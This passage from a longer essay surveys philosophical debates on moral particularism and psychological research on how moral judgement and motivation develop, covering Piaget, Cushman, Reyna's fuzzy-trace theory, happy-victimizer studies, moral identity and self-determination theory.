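Both have a point, because one concerns the player's aim and the other the means. In the game, a grandmaster has a single basic value. A rule that reproduced all of the grandmaster's moves in terms a beginner could follow would be far too long to write down. Improving at chess lengthens this rule without adding any basic values. Similarly, a person who has learned exactly when to lie may care only about other people's welfare and have become very good at promoting it.

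So complex moral skill is not evidence of whether a person's basic values are simple or complex. If people learn ethics through regret, the number of their basic values depends on what they regret. One person might regret only the harm they cause, while another might also regret breaking a promise that turned out not to matter to anyone.

We might learn more from what people feel after a sacrifice. A chess player who gives up her queen to force checkmate has lost nothing she wanted for its own sake. But Ross thinks that someone who rightly breaks a promise to a friend so that she can help someone else still recognises a duty to keep it. She may apologise and try to make it up to her friend, even though she would do the same again. This suggests that the promise was more than a means to an end. A utilitarian could still say that the apology was useful because it repaired trust, or that the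 feeling behind it was just a habit.

### A pattern that need not be short

In 2000 the philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith challenged particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*. They describe someone who hears that an act involved breaking a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right. When she learns that many more people died as a result, she goes back to thinking it was wrong. A simple rule would explain all three judgements, namely that people should keep their promises unless breaking them saves lives on balance.

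Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument is about how people learn moral words. A child hears people call a limited number of acts wrong and then applies the word to new ones, mostly in ways that others understand and accept. If wrong acts had nothing in common except being wrong, the examples would give the child no guidance about new cases. They conclude that wrong acts must share a pattern, even if people who have learned it cannot state it.

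Critics of particularism have targeted its "shapeless" version, which holds that the acts a moral word applies to have nothing in common that we could describe in non-moral terms. Tsu defends this version in *Shapelessness and predication* and finds no compelling argument against it. Other particularists explain differently how people learn moral concepts. Dancy compares these concepts to the word "and". English speakers understand both "two and two make four" and "the smoke rose higher and higher", and he thinks they do so without relying on one core meaning. McDowell had already argued that learning becomes more mysterious if we assume that pupils guess a universal formula from a few examples. He thinks examples are enough because teachers and pupils share a human nature and a way of life, and so recognize the same similarities.

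McDowell may be right that children have no formula in their heads. But if people reliably see the same cases as similar, their judgements have a pattern, whether or not anyone outside their way of life could describe it.

The argument from learning counts against the claim that morality has no pattern, but it does little to show that the pattern is short. Suppose that moral cases differ in 30 yes/no features, which gives more than a billion possible cases, and that someone has learned from 10,000 examples labelled right or wrong. The labels supply at most 10,000 bits of information. If this person now judges new cases reliably, what they learned must compress the billion verdicts into something far shorter. But 10,000 bits leave room for more than 800 separate rules with two conditions each, such as "wrong if intended and not consented to". Any tendencies the person was born with could make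 the whole pattern longer still. A utilitarian's single principle would fit within this limit, and so would Ross's seven duties with hundreds of exceptions.

### Predictions for development and expertise

If Ross is right, the number of a person's basic values should stop falling well before it reaches one. People who reflect carefully on the case for a single value should often understand it and still care about promises, gratitude and fairness for their own sake.

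The skill model predicts that rule length increases with experience, even as people mention fewer rules and decide more quickly. The number of considerations per judgement should depend on how researchers measure it. If McDowell is right, a mature person may explain a decision by mentioning only the one fact that stood out, but changing any of many other facts could have made a different one stand out. Context variation should also remain high in maturity, because a consideration that matters a lot in one setting may not matter at all in another.

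If this view is right, experienced people should agree about particular cases more often than about the principles behind them, as the members of the US commission on research with human subjects did. They should also make worse decisions about familiar kinds of case when they have to follow their own stated rules. The view would be hard to defend if researchers could fit a short formula to experienced people's verdicts on familiar cases and use it to predict their verdicts on unfamiliar ones as accurately as an experienced colleague could.

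## Whether experience reduces the number of considerations in a judgement

People might mature morally by taking more features of a case into account, or by learning which ones they can ignore. Kohlberg's theory implies the first, since someone at Stage 6 has to consider the position of everyone involved. The psychologist Valerie Reyna thinks people come to rely more on the simple meaning of a situation and less on its details, which suggests the second. The Dreyfus skill model falls between the two, because its experts decide without deliberating but respond to finer differences than beginners do.

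### From outcomes to intentions

The oldest evidence comes from Jean Piaget's research in the 1930s on how children judge accidents. *Explaining the U-Shaped Development of Intent-Based Moral Judgments* (Margoni and Surian, 2016) describes a typical task, in which one child means well but breaks 15 cups by accident, and another breaks a single cup while misbehaving. Children of 6 or 7 usually thought the first child was naughtier, while older children usually chose the second. Piaget concluded that children first judge by outcomes and later by intentions. If he was right, children replace one consideration with another as they grow older, and still use only one per judgement.

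Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013), in *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, tested this with 293 children aged 4 to 8 at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and one about a failed attempt. In one pair of stories, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs but breaks his mother's mirror. Another boy throws a ball at the mirror, but it lands in the box. After each story, the child said whether the character was bad and naughty, and whether he should be punished.

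Between the ages of 4 and 8, condemnation of accidents fell by about 40 percentage points and condemnation of failed attempts rose by about 20. But even the 4-year-olds gave some weight to both outcome and intention. They condemned 45% of failed attempts, compared with 17% of cases in which a boy meant no harm and did none, and they condemned accidents less often than deliberate damage.

The two questions produced different patterns. These are the children's first judgements about the first story they heard, which neither the other story nor the other judgement could have influenced:

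| | Accident | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Is the character naughty? | 34% yes | 77% yes |
| Should the character be punished? | 53% yes | 56% yes |

Children were 43 points more likely to call the character naughty after a failed attempt than after an accident, but only 3 points more likely to want him punished. The second gap was small because intention and outcome counted about equally in judgements about punishment, whereas intention counted for much more in judgements of naughtiness.

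The 4-year-olds did not separate the questions in this way. Summed over both kinds of story, the gap between the questions was 26 points at age 5 and 46 points at age 8. Children were less likely to say that someone who caused an accident should be punished if they had first decided whether he was naughty (30%, compared with 52% of those who heard the punishment question first). The order made hardly any difference to how many called him naughty. Cushman and colleagues infer that children acquire a new idea of wrongness, based on intention, which then limits whom they are willing to punish. But they tested each child only once, so they could not observe one idea developing before the other.

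Adults also keep the older consideration, the outcome. Suppose two nannies each leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day while they buy groceries. One car's vents happen to be open and the baby is unharmed, but the other's close automatically and the baby dies. People tend to think the two nannies acted equally wrongly but want to punish the second much more severely.

A 4-year-old seems to make a single judgement, whether the person was bad, based on both outcome and intention. Adults judge wrongness and punishment separately. They base wrongness almost entirely on intention, but punishment still on both. With age, then, people use fewer considerations to judge wrongness and the same number to judge punishment, but can make more separate judgements about one act.

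### Do infants already judge by intention?

Margoni and Surian doubt that preschoolers acquire a new moral idea. They cite an experiment in which 8-month-olds watched puppets try to help or hinder another puppet. The infants preferred a helper to a hinderer even if the helper failed, and they did not prefer a successful helper to an unsuccessful one. In another experiment, 9-month-olds became more impatient with an adult who was unwilling to give them a toy than with one who was unable to.

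These results would make the path U-shaped, with infants judging by intention, preschoolers mostly by outcome, and older children by intention again. Margoni and Surian find it implausible that children would lose a way of judging and then regain it. They suggest that preschoolers still understand that intentions matter but lack the self-control to ignore a striking outcome when an adult questions them.

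Preschoolers perform better when the task is easier. In *Preschoolers Focus on Others' Intentions When Forming Sociomoral Judgments*, 3- and 4-year-olds watched live puppet shows that fully acted out what each character was trying to do. When the outcomes did not help tell the puppets apart, both age groups used intentions to decide which puppet was nicer and which should be punished. When outcome and intention conflicted, 4-year-olds still went by intention, but 3-year-olds did not distinguish between the puppets. We would expect this if 3-year-olds already consider intention but cannot yet weigh it against a competing consideration.

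The infant evidence is weaker. It depends on treating an infant's choice of puppet as a moral evaluation, and infants may not reliably choose the helper. Dozens of laboratories in the ManyBabies project later jointly ran a basic version of the helper and hinderer experiment and found no overall preference for the helper.

Poor self-control also cannot easily explain why older children judge naughtiness and punishment differently. Ignoring a broken mirror should take as much self-control when judging naughtiness as when judging punishment. The most likely explanation is that children have some grasp of intention very early, get better at using it, and also reorganise their moral ideas around it. The evidence counts most clearly against Piaget's view that intentions replace outcomes, since outcomes never stop mattering.

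Children also learn to let a wrongdoer's intention affect how much weight they give the outcome. According to *Inter-group trade-off between intentions and outcomes in children's forgiveness*, the outcome made much less difference to children's forgiveness when the wrongdoer had acted unintentionally. A rule that reproduced these children's judgements would have to include this dependence, so it would be longer than a list of the two considerations.

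### Two kinds of memory

According to Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, described in *A new intuitionism* (2012), people form two kinds of memory of the same information. Verbatim memory keeps the exact words, numbers or pictures, and gist memory keeps the bottom-line meaning. Someone who reads "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table" may remember those words, and will probably also understand that the bird is under the table. Later they may wrongly believe that they read that too.

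Reyna concludes that people store the exact words of a sentence and its gist separately and roughly in parallel, and that memory for the words fades sooner. Psychologists used to think that people extract the gist from their memory of the words and then forget the words. If so, people who recognise sentences they have read should also be more likely to accept new sentences with the same meaning. Reyna and a colleague found no such connection soon after people had read the sentences. A connection appeared a week later, because people had forgotten the exact words and were judging both kinds of sentence by their gist.

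People can also represent the gist of a number at several levels. At the crudest level they distinguish only between some and none, at the next between more and less, and at finer levels they come closer to the exact number. According to Reyna, adults start with the crudest distinction and move to a finer one only if the first does not separate their options.

In a well-known problem, a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, and most people choose the certain one. But when researchers describe the same programmes in terms of deaths, most people prefer the gamble to the certain death of 400.

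In Reyna's explanation, an adult who reads the first version sees a choice between saving some people and saving either some or none. This is enough to tell the options apart, so the adult ignores the exact numbers, remembers that saving some people is better than saving none, and chooses the certain programme. In the second version, the choice is between some people dying and either some or none dying. It is better for nobody to die than for some people to die, so the adult chooses the gamble.

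Reyna and her colleagues tested this explanation by drawing attention to different parts of the gamble. When people focused on the 1/3 chance of saving 600, the difference between the two versions disappeared, even though rival theories use those same numbers to explain the difference. The difference grew when people focused on the 2/3 chance of saving nobody, and also when the researchers replaced all the numbers with vague words such as "some".

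The exact numbers remain a consideration in adults' choices, though a minor one. Reyna (2018), in *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, notes that the preference for the certain programme weakens if the gamble offers a 1/3 chance of saving 630 people, which is 210 on average.

### Less detail from adolescence to adulthood

Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that people rely more on gist as they grow up, even though they also get better at calculating. Adults should therefore make some mistakes that children do not, a pattern Reyna calls developmental reversal.

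When preschoolers can gamble for prizes, they choose in much the same way whether they stand to win two prizes or to receive four and lose two. From about second grade, children tend to gamble when the options are described as gains and to play safe when they are described as losses. This is the opposite of what adults do, and Reyna thinks the reason is that children of this age compare the sizes of the prizes.

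The adult pattern first appears in early adolescence, and only when the prizes are small, as in a choice between one prize for certain and a 50% chance of two. When the choice is between 30 prizes for certain and a 50% chance of 60, even high school students show the children's pattern. The two options have the same average payoff in both cases, but adolescents find it easier to treat 1 and 2 as "some" than 30 and 60. Adults rarely show the children's pattern. Unlike preschoolers, they respond differently to two descriptions of the same outcome, which makes them less rational by one common standard.

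These findings concern precision more than the number of considerations. In Reyna's view, second graders attend mainly to how many prizes they could get. Adults notice both the prizes and the chances, but sort each into rough categories. An adult who asks "some or none?" and "certain or uncertain?" uses less detail but more considerations than a child who compares 30 with 60.

Reyna argues that the same change helps explain why adults take fewer dangerous risks than adolescents. If someone offers an adult a million dollars to play Russian roulette, the adult refuses at once, while an adolescent may weigh the money against the risk. Adolescents who agreed with simple statements such as "Avoid risk" reported fewer sexual partners. In a randomised trial that Reyna and her colleagues ran with more than 800 adolescents, those who learned to see the gist of risky choices took fewer risks over the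 following year than those in either of two other courses. The trial is good evidence that simple principles can protect teenagers, but the principles mostly concerned the teenagers' own safety.

Older people do not always look at less information than younger people. In *The Influence of Verbatim Versus Gist Formatting* (Nolte, Loeckenhoff and Reyna, 2020), 68 younger and 66 older adults looked up similar amounts of information before choosing health insurance. The older adults looked up more when the information came as gist, such as "good" or "extremely poor", than when it came as exact numbers.

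### Moral values as gist

Reyna and Casillas extended the theory to moral reasoning in 2009. As Reyna summarises their view, people store moral values in memory as gist, such as "Thou shalt not kill" or the idea that everyone should receive the same if all else is equal. They make a decision by representing the situation and then applying whichever values it brings to mind. Both steps are necessary. Someone who saw the disease problem as a choice between some and none, but did not value human life, would have no reason to prefer either programme.

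On this account, two people can disagree because they have different values, because the situation reminds them of different values, or because they see different meanings in it. A person's moral judgements could therefore change with experience while their basic values stay the same. The theory doesn't specify how many values people have, but it implies that people retrieve each one in a simple form.

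One of the reversals Reyna describes is clearly moral. Researchers asked people to donate either to one needy child or to a group that included the same child. Adults donated money, and children donated sweets. Younger children gave more to the group. This preference gradually reversed as children got older, and adults gave more to the single child.

Here people seem to lose a consideration as they grow up, since adults do not give more when more children need help. This fits fuzzy-trace theory as a description of how people choose. But the number of children in need surely matters, and the younger children seem to judge this better. People can therefore rely on fewer considerations as they gain experience without judging any better.

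### How many cues experts use

Reyna expects experts to differ from novices much as adults differ from children. Reyna and Lloyd (2006), in *Physician Decision Making and Cardiac Risk*, compared students and physicians with different amounts of relevant knowledge. Each participant judged nine hypothetical patients at three levels of cardiac risk. The more knowledgeable groups relied on fewer dimensions of information but distinguished the levels of risk better. They also made sharper all-or-none distinctions between decisions.

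The experts still made errors similar to those of people with less knowledge when estimating the probability that a patient had at least one of two conditions. Reyna describes research on emergency room decisions in which about a third of physicians' judgements broke the rules of probability. For instance, physicians would say that a patient was less likely to have at least one of two heart problems than to have a specific one of them.

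Physicians may also leave out something important. In another study, Reyna told 82 physicians about a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that is 80% accurate, and asked whether a patient who tests positive has closer to a 30% or a 70% chance of having the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 80 of them test positive, but so do 180 of the 900 who are healthy. So 80 of the 260 patients who test positive have the disease, or about 31%. Only 31% of the physicians chose the right answer, fewer than the half expected from guessing. The others seem to have relied on the test's accuracy and neglected how rare the disease was.

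In a study outside medicine, experienced burglars, police officers and graduate students judged which of two homes was more likely to be burgled, using eight cues such as location. A strategy called take-the-best predicted the burglars' and police officers' choices most accurately. Someone using it checks the cues in order of importance and decides on the first one that differs between the homes. The students' choices better fit a weighted sum of all the cues. However, the burglars and police officers disagreed about which cues were important.

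It is unclear how far such results apply to other kinds of expertise. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, reviewed two bodies of research that disagreed about experts, and traced the disagreement to the fields they had studied. Decision researchers had looked mainly at experts who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists mainly at stable fields such as physics. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus that such expertise emerges only under certain conditions. Moral judgement is closer to clinical psychology than to physics, because it is about people and those who get it wrong may never find out.

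### How much a single gist can contain

An expert who looks at only one or two cues may still need to know a great deal to choose them. Suppose the eight cues about a home are all yes/no features. Someone who uses take-the-best has to know whether each cue makes burglary more or less likely, which takes 8 bits, and how the cues rank in importance, which takes about 15 more because there are 40,320 possible rankings. If any two homes have an even chance of differing on each cue, this person will look at only about two cues before deciding. Someone who just counts the cues that point to burglary at each home needs only the first 8 of those 23 bits, but looks at all eight cues every time.

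People who judge by gist also seem to know more as they gain experience, even though they have less to think about. Reyna points out that a 20% chance of rain is low while a 20% chance of a heart attack is high. A doctor who thinks "high risk" has a very simple thought, but had to learn which patients it applies to. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* describes a model of brain development in which individual experiences gradually build up into more abstract memories, which experienced people can use as shortcuts. Burglars also remember the signs that matter to a burglary better than householders and students do.

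Defenders of fuzzy-trace theory accept that experts know more. According to *Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making*, the theory also predicts that experts rely more on gist than their extra knowledge alone would explain. The prize experiments support this prediction somewhat, because even young children know the difference between some and none. The prediction is harder to test with physicians, because those who rely more on gist also know more.

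Experts may also use more cues than they appear to. A cardiologist might mention only a patient's chest pain, but if a different age or different test results would have changed the gist, the patient's age and results affected the judgement too. McDowell expected something similar in ethics, where one fact stands out to a good person only because of many others. Researchers need many cases to find these hidden considerations. With nine patients, they can separate the effects of at most eight features, even if physicians simply add the features together.

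None of these studies of physicians and burglars involved judgements of right and wrong. The research on moral judgement mostly involved children or a few hypothetical choices, and Cushman and colleagues varied only outcome and intention. Nucci and Turiel's story about the ten-dollar note comes closer to testing whether adolescents use more detail than older people. Who had dropped the money strongly affected the 14-year-olds' verdicts and had much less effect on the 17-year-olds', as Reyna might expect. But it also had little effect on the 8-year-olds' verdicts, although on her account younger children should rely on gist even less than adolescents do.

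## How moral motives change from early childhood to later adulthood

Someone can consider every relevant feature of a case, judge it correctly and still not care about it. Many 4-year-olds seem to be in this position with theft, since they know that stealing is wrong but expect a thief to feel happy. Psychologists call this the happy victimizer finding, and much of the research on how moral motivation develops starts from it.

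### The happy thief

Gertrud Nunner-Winkler and Beate Sodian carried out the first systematic experiments in 1988. *Happy Victimizing in Emerging Adulthood* (Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko, 2020) describes the methods they used. Children aged 4, 6 and 8 heard a story about a child tempted to take someone else's sweets while the owner was away. To check that the listener knew the rule, the experimenter asked whether the child in the story was allowed to take them. In one version the child then took the sweets, and the experimenter asked how that child felt.

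*A Longitudinal Investigation of the Happy Victimizer Tendency in Childhood* (Jambon, Colasante and Malti, 2021) reports that children of every age studied said stealing was wrong. Yet 74% of the 4-year-olds expected a thief to feel good, compared with 40% of the 6-year-olds and 10% of the 8-year-olds. The children who expected this explained that the thief now had what he wanted.

Children are less likely to expect a wrongdoer to feel happy when they imagine being the wrongdoer themselves. In studies that Jambon and colleagues review, 42–65% of 4- and 5-year-olds still expected to feel good, but only 3–6% of 7- to 9-year-olds did. In *Psychological processes in young bullies versus bully‐victims*, young children called acts such as pushing a child off a swing "not okay" in 99% of their answers, but 42% of the emotions they expected to feel afterwards were positive.

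Nunner-Winkler takes a child's expectation of feeling bad about breaking a rule as a sign that the child is committed to the rule and does not merely know it. On this reading, happy victimizers lack moral motivation. But small children may have motives that they cannot yet describe. Nunner-Winkler and Sodian (2020) acknowledge in *Moral Emotions and Moral Motivation Beyond Childhood* that 2-year-olds already show guilt, but that most children do not understand until about 8 that a person can have conflicting feelings.

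Young children may care about the victim but be too focused on the sweets to say so. In one experiment, children aged 4 to 7 were less likely to expect the wrongdoer to feel happy if they had to wait before answering. Another possibility is that young children do not yet care very much about the victim. Growing up would reveal an existing motive under the first explanation and add a new one under the second.

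Jambon and colleagues compared these explanations by interviewing 150 Canadian children about shoving and stealing once a year from age 4 to 6. At the start, caregivers rated each child's sympathy and self-control. At age 4, the more sympathetic children were less likely to expect to feel good after doing these things. Children with more self-control changed their answers faster over the next two years. Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Some 4-year-olds care more about the victim than others do, and this concern probably has more influence as children learn to resist temptation.

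### The Munich study

The Munich Longitudinal Study on the Genesis of Individual Competencies (LOGIC) followed more than 200 children from preschool to early adulthood. The proportion who expected a wrongdoer to feel good after an act such as stealing a toy fell from 76% at age 4 to 23% at age 8. There was no similar fall in stories where a child refused to share. Children tend to see sharing as less obligatory than not stealing, so they may have thought the child had less to regret.

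*Moral emotion attributions and personality traits as long-term predictors of antisocial conduct* (Krettenauer, Asendorpf and Nunner-Winkler, 2013) describes the harder stories that the participants heard at 18 and 23. In one, you have promised to hold your bicycle for a buyer at a reduced price, and then someone else offers the full price. In another, you find a wallet that a poor-looking old woman has lost. The participants said what they would do, how they would feel, and why. Two coders rated how strong their moral motivation was from 1 to 5. People scored high if they firmly chose the moral action and gave almost entirely moral reasons, and low if they talked mostly about profit or staying out of trouble.

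Moral motivation grew somewhat stronger on average between ages 18 and 23. The share of participants who scored high rose from about 40% to 47%, and the share who scored low fell from 26% to 18%. The 18% who scored low at 23 still cared mainly about what they stood to gain.

Individuals changed much more than the averages suggest. Scores at 18 and 23 correlated at only 0.36. Scores at 9 and 18 correlated at −0.21, so children who scored above average at 9 tended to score slightly below average at 18. This may be partly because the researchers changed their method. They scored children only on the emotions the children expected a wrongdoer to feel, but scored young adults on their choices and reasons as well.

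Krettenauer, Asendorpf and Nunner-Winkler studied antisocial conduct, from fare-dodging to criminal charges, in 143 of the participants at age 23. The emotions they had expected as children also failed to predict this conduct, but their answers at 18 did predict it, even after the researchers controlled for conscientiousness and agreeableness. However, an analysis of 42 studies, with more than 8,000 participants aged 4 to 20, found that expected emotions were related to behaviour in every age group. The link was strongest between antisocial behaviour and the emotions people expected to feel themselves, with a moderate effect of about half a standard deviation. Young children's answers therefore seem to reflect something of their current motives, but to reveal little about the motives they will have as adults.

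Some adults also give happy victimizer answers. In a study of 271 business students that Nunner-Winkler and Sodian discuss, 31% to 49% did so, depending on the story. The researchers had not asked whether the students thought the act was wrong, so some may have disagreed with the rule. Adults' answers can also mislead because people may mispredict their feelings. In experiments that Gutzwiller-Helfenfinger and Latzko cite, people predicted that they would feel guilty if they cheated, but those who did cheat ended up in a better mood than those who did not.

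### Do good people want to do what is right?

Nunner-Winkler argues that mature moral motivation is a general wish to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. When children in the Munich study expected a wrongdoer to feel bad, they often explained that the act was wrong, without mentioning punishment or pity for the victim. A person with this general wish could take on a new duty without a new motive, once she learned that the duty existed.

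In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argues that good people care directly about honesty, the welfare of their families and friends, and people getting what they deserve. He calls caring only about rightness as such a "fetish". He imagines someone who plans to vote for one party, hears a convincing argument that it would be right to vote for another, and then wants to do so. Some philosophers explain her new motive by saying that she wanted all along to do what was right. Smith objects that she would then care about the new party's aims only as a way of doing right.

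Hallvard Lillehammer replied in *Smith on Moral Fetishism* (1997) that a wish to do right can be admirable when other motives fail. Suppose Mara has quarrelled with Jonas and for a week does not care how he feels. She drives him to the hospital anyway, because she promised to and thinks she should. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir (1999) also replied that a wish to be moral can help produce direct concerns. Someone might start giving money to the poor because she thinks she ought to, and later care about them for their own sake.

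This dispute affects how many basic values we think a mature person has. Nunner-Winkler describes such a person as having one basic moral value, and Smith describes them as having several. If Smith's critics are right, a person can have all the values Smith describes and also a general wish to do right. People of all three kinds could make the same choices.

A single wish to do right is simple, like a chess grandmaster's wish to win, but acting on it takes detailed knowledge. Someone who wanted only to do right would still need a full account of what is right, which might be as long as Ross's list of duties with hundreds of exceptions.

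The Munich scores cannot settle the matter, because the coders counted both moral principles and harm to others as moral reasons. A man who returns the wallet because it is right and one who returns it because the old woman needs her money could both get the top score. It would be more revealing to see whether people still care about the outcome when a duty disappears. Suppose Mara has promised to lend a colleague her car, then discovers that he lied to get her to agree and so no longer owes it to him. If she only wanted to do right, she should stop caring whether he gets to work. If she is still sorry that he will be late, she cared about him as well.

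### Wanting to be a moral person

People may also act well because they want to be a certain kind of person. Researchers study this as moral identity, or how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of who they are. They usually measure it by asking people how important being honest, fair or kind is to them, sometimes compared with being athletic or organised. Krettenauer and Hertz (2015), in *What Develops in Moral Identities?*, cite a review of 77 studies, most of which found that people with a stronger moral identity behave somewhat better.

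Psychologists generally expected moral identity to form during adolescence, when people begin to describe themselves in terms of their beliefs and ideals. If it did, older teenagers should score higher on moral identity than younger ones. Krettenauer and Hertz list several large comparisons of age groups and two studies that followed adolescents over time, none of which found an increase. *Moral Identity as Moral Ideal Self* (2014) also found no relationship with age.

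Krettenauer and Hertz think researchers were looking for the wrong kind of change in moral identity, though sceptics could conclude that it is a stable difference between people and hardly develops. A 15-year-old and a 40-year-old may both say that honesty is very important to them, but the teenager may value it mainly at home or as a way to avoid trouble. Krettenauer and Hertz recommend studying where people's values matter to them, why they matter, and how people explain their own moral failures. On moral failures, one study found that adults connected their past wrongdoing with who they are now more often than adolescents did.

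Moral identity may also strengthen too slowly for studies of teenagers to detect. Krettenauer, Murua and Jia (2016) interviewed 252 people aged 14 to 65 in Ontario for *Age-Related Differences in Moral Identity Across Adulthood*. Older participants tended to have a stronger moral identity, but the correlation was only 0.22, so age accounted for about 5% of the variation between people. *Who Cares More About Having Moral Traits?*, which covers 67 countries, also reports small positive links with age within countries.

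Moral identity may not be a motive in its own right. Krettenauer (2020) treats it as a goal, arguing that people want to maintain their moral identity and so are motivated to act morally. Smith's objection seems to apply here too, since someone who helps a friend in order to remain a good person is thinking partly about herself. Krettenauer and Victor's earlier paper, *Why Be Moral? Moral Identity Motivation and Age* (2017), avoids the problem by separating the motive for an act from the motivation to stick to it when other wishes get in the way. On that account, Mara helps Jonas because he needs help, and her moral identity stops her from giving up when helping becomes inconvenient.

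### Values at home, at work and in the community

Krettenauer, Murua and Jia also measured how much people's moral identity varied between contexts. Each participant read a list of 80 qualities, such as being honest, generous or law-abiding, and chose the 12 to 15 that best defined a highly moral person. They then arranged magnetic labels for those qualities on three diagrams to show how important each one was to them in their family, at work or school, and in the community. The researchers converted the positions into ratings from 1 to 4.

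The researchers calculated context variation much as Daniel and colleagues had, but adjusted it for the person's overall rating level. Someone who rates honesty 4 at home, 3 in the community and 2 at work has an average of 3, the same as someone who rates it 3 everywhere, but has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.

Context variation rose between the ages of 14 and 25 and then fell, but both trends were weak. The overall correlation with age was −0.13, so age accounted for less than 2% of the differences between people, and the early rise was only just statistically significant.

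A much larger study supports the first part of this pattern. Daniel and colleagues surveyed Israeli and German adolescents and found that the average score for context variation was 0.93 among those aged about 16 and 0.83 among those aged about 11. The difference is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which means that a randomly chosen adolescent from the older group would score higher than one from the younger group about 57% of the time.

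Together, the two studies suggest that context variation rises from late childhood to the mid-twenties and falls during adulthood. But neither followed the same people over time, and no single study covers the whole period from 11 to 65. The studies also used different values. Daniel and colleagues asked everyone about the same four, including achievement, which many people would not call moral, while the adults in Ontario rated qualities they had chosen themselves. The 60-year-olds in the Ontario study also grew up in a different period from the teenagers, and may always have been more consistent.

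Surroundings seem to matter as well as age. In both Israel and Germany, adolescents from families that had immigrated from the former Soviet Union had slightly higher context variation than other adolescents, and those who had migrated themselves had more than those whose parents had. Teenagers who face different expectations at home and at school apparently learn to value different things in each place. This could also help explain the decline in adulthood, because adults have more freedom than teenagers to choose surroundings that suit their values, such as their jobs and friends.

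The decline fits Kohlberg's expectation that people become more consistent as they mature, but is harder to reconcile with the idea that the importance of a good person's values keeps changing from one setting to another. It is only weak evidence against that idea, because a woman who says honesty is equally important to her at home and at work may still think it matters a great deal in one conversation and hardly at all in the next.

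Older participants chose about as many qualities from the list as younger ones did, and placed more of them in the "very important" circle (correlations with age were 0.21 to 0.28). Integrity and keeping to rules mattered more to older people, while tolerance and hard work mattered more to younger ones. We cannot tell from this how many of these qualities anyone valued for their own sake, but older people's moral concerns seem to have become more consistent without becoming fewer.

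### From outside pressure to personal conviction

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, distinguishes several kinds of motivation for meeting a social expectation. If Mara returns a banknote because she would get into trouble for keeping it, her motivation is external. If she returns it to avoid feeling ashamed, her motivation is introjected, meaning that she has taken in other people's expectations without agreeing with them. Her motivation is identified if she thinks honesty is important, and integrated if being honest is part of the person she wants to be. Researchers usually group the first two as external motives and the last two as internal ones.

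A person can have all four motives for a single act, so they are not stages. But the theory predicts a gradual shift towards internal motives, as long as people's surroundings support it.

Studies of adolescents have found a clear decline in less internal motives, but no clear rise in internal ones. In one study that Krettenauer and Hertz describe, 15- to 17-year-olds relied relatively more on internal motives as they got older (*r* = 0.16), but mainly because introjected motives became weaker. In another, which followed people aged 13 to 19 for a year, external motives declined while internal motives did not change significantly. Moral motivation may become more internal at this age simply because young people worry less about punishment and approval.

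Over a wider age range, both kinds of motive seem to change. Krettenauer and Victor used the same Ontario interviews, in which participants had also explained why their most important values mattered to them. They counted self-interest and reputation as external motives, and personal ideals, concern for others and setting a good example as internal ones. They grouped the wish to keep relationships working separately because it could be external or internal. This table shows the average number of kinds of motive people mentioned in each context. The totals are sums of the three rows.

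| Type of motive | Age 14–18 | Age 19–25 | Age 26–45 | Age 46–65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Relationships | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Internal | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Total | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Adolescents mentioned external motives almost three times as often as internal ones. By middle age the two were equally common, and most of the change had happened by the mid-twenties or soon after. The total number of motives hardly changed, and people at every age gave about one kind of motive per context. This count is rough because participants could explain several values together and may not have mentioned every motive they had.

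Only about 5% of all answers mentioned other people's well-being, compared with 32% that mentioned self-interest and 16% that mentioned personal ideals. This may be weaker evidence against Smith's claim that good people care directly about others than it seems, because the interviewer had asked why qualities such as kindness were very important "to you", which invites people to talk about themselves. Someone who values being kind may also think it too obvious to add that kindness helps people. When Sengsavang and colleagues asked children why they would want to help, share or care, they mostly talked about other people's needs and feelings.

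### More abstract values

If people compress their values as they grow older, they should come to care more about general values, such as being fair, and less about particular ones, such as letting everyone have a turn. Lefebvre, Goddeeris and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Moral Identity Goal Characteristics*. They adapted a standard moral identity questionnaire to describe moral qualities at different levels of abstraction, and gave it to 628 Canadians aged 13–14, 17–20 or 50–76. Older participants placed more importance on abstract qualities relative to concrete ones, and on internal motives relative to external ones.

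This is probably the most direct evidence that people's moral motives become more general with age, but it does not show that abstract values replace concrete ones. Lefebvre and colleagues found that the two were less closely related in older groups. If people came to see their concrete values as special cases of abstract ones, we might expect the opposite, since anyone who cared a lot about fairness would also care about taking turns. Perhaps older people express the same abstract value in different ways. One person might show concern for others by volunteering at a hospice and another by looking after grandchildren, so we could not infer much from either activity about how important caring was to them. The study also left out people between 21 and 49, and compared different people at each age.

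### When self-interest and morality merge

For *Some Do Care* (1992), the psychologists Anne Colby and William Damon interviewed 23 Americans to learn what motivates people who devote much of their lives to a moral cause. Experts had helped them identify these people as moral exemplars, and they included civil rights activists and people who worked with the poor. Few of them described their lives as a sacrifice. Their personal goals largely matched what they thought was right, so they acted with little doubt or hesitation. They resemble McDowell's virtuous person, who hardly notices reasons against acting well.

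Many of the exemplars reasoned at Kohlberg's conventional level, so exceptional commitment to moral aims does not seem to require an advanced theory of morality. But Colby and Damon had no comparison group, and most people who look back on their life's work may feel that it was what they wanted, whether or not it served a moral aim.

Jeremy Frimer and Lawrence Walker made the idea easier to test with a model that distinguishes agency, the pursuit of one's own goals, from communion, the pursuit of other people's. According to Krettenauer and Hertz, Frimer and Walker think people usually experience these as competing motives and mature morally when they learn to satisfy one through the other. Someone who loves to lead, for example, might set up a charity.

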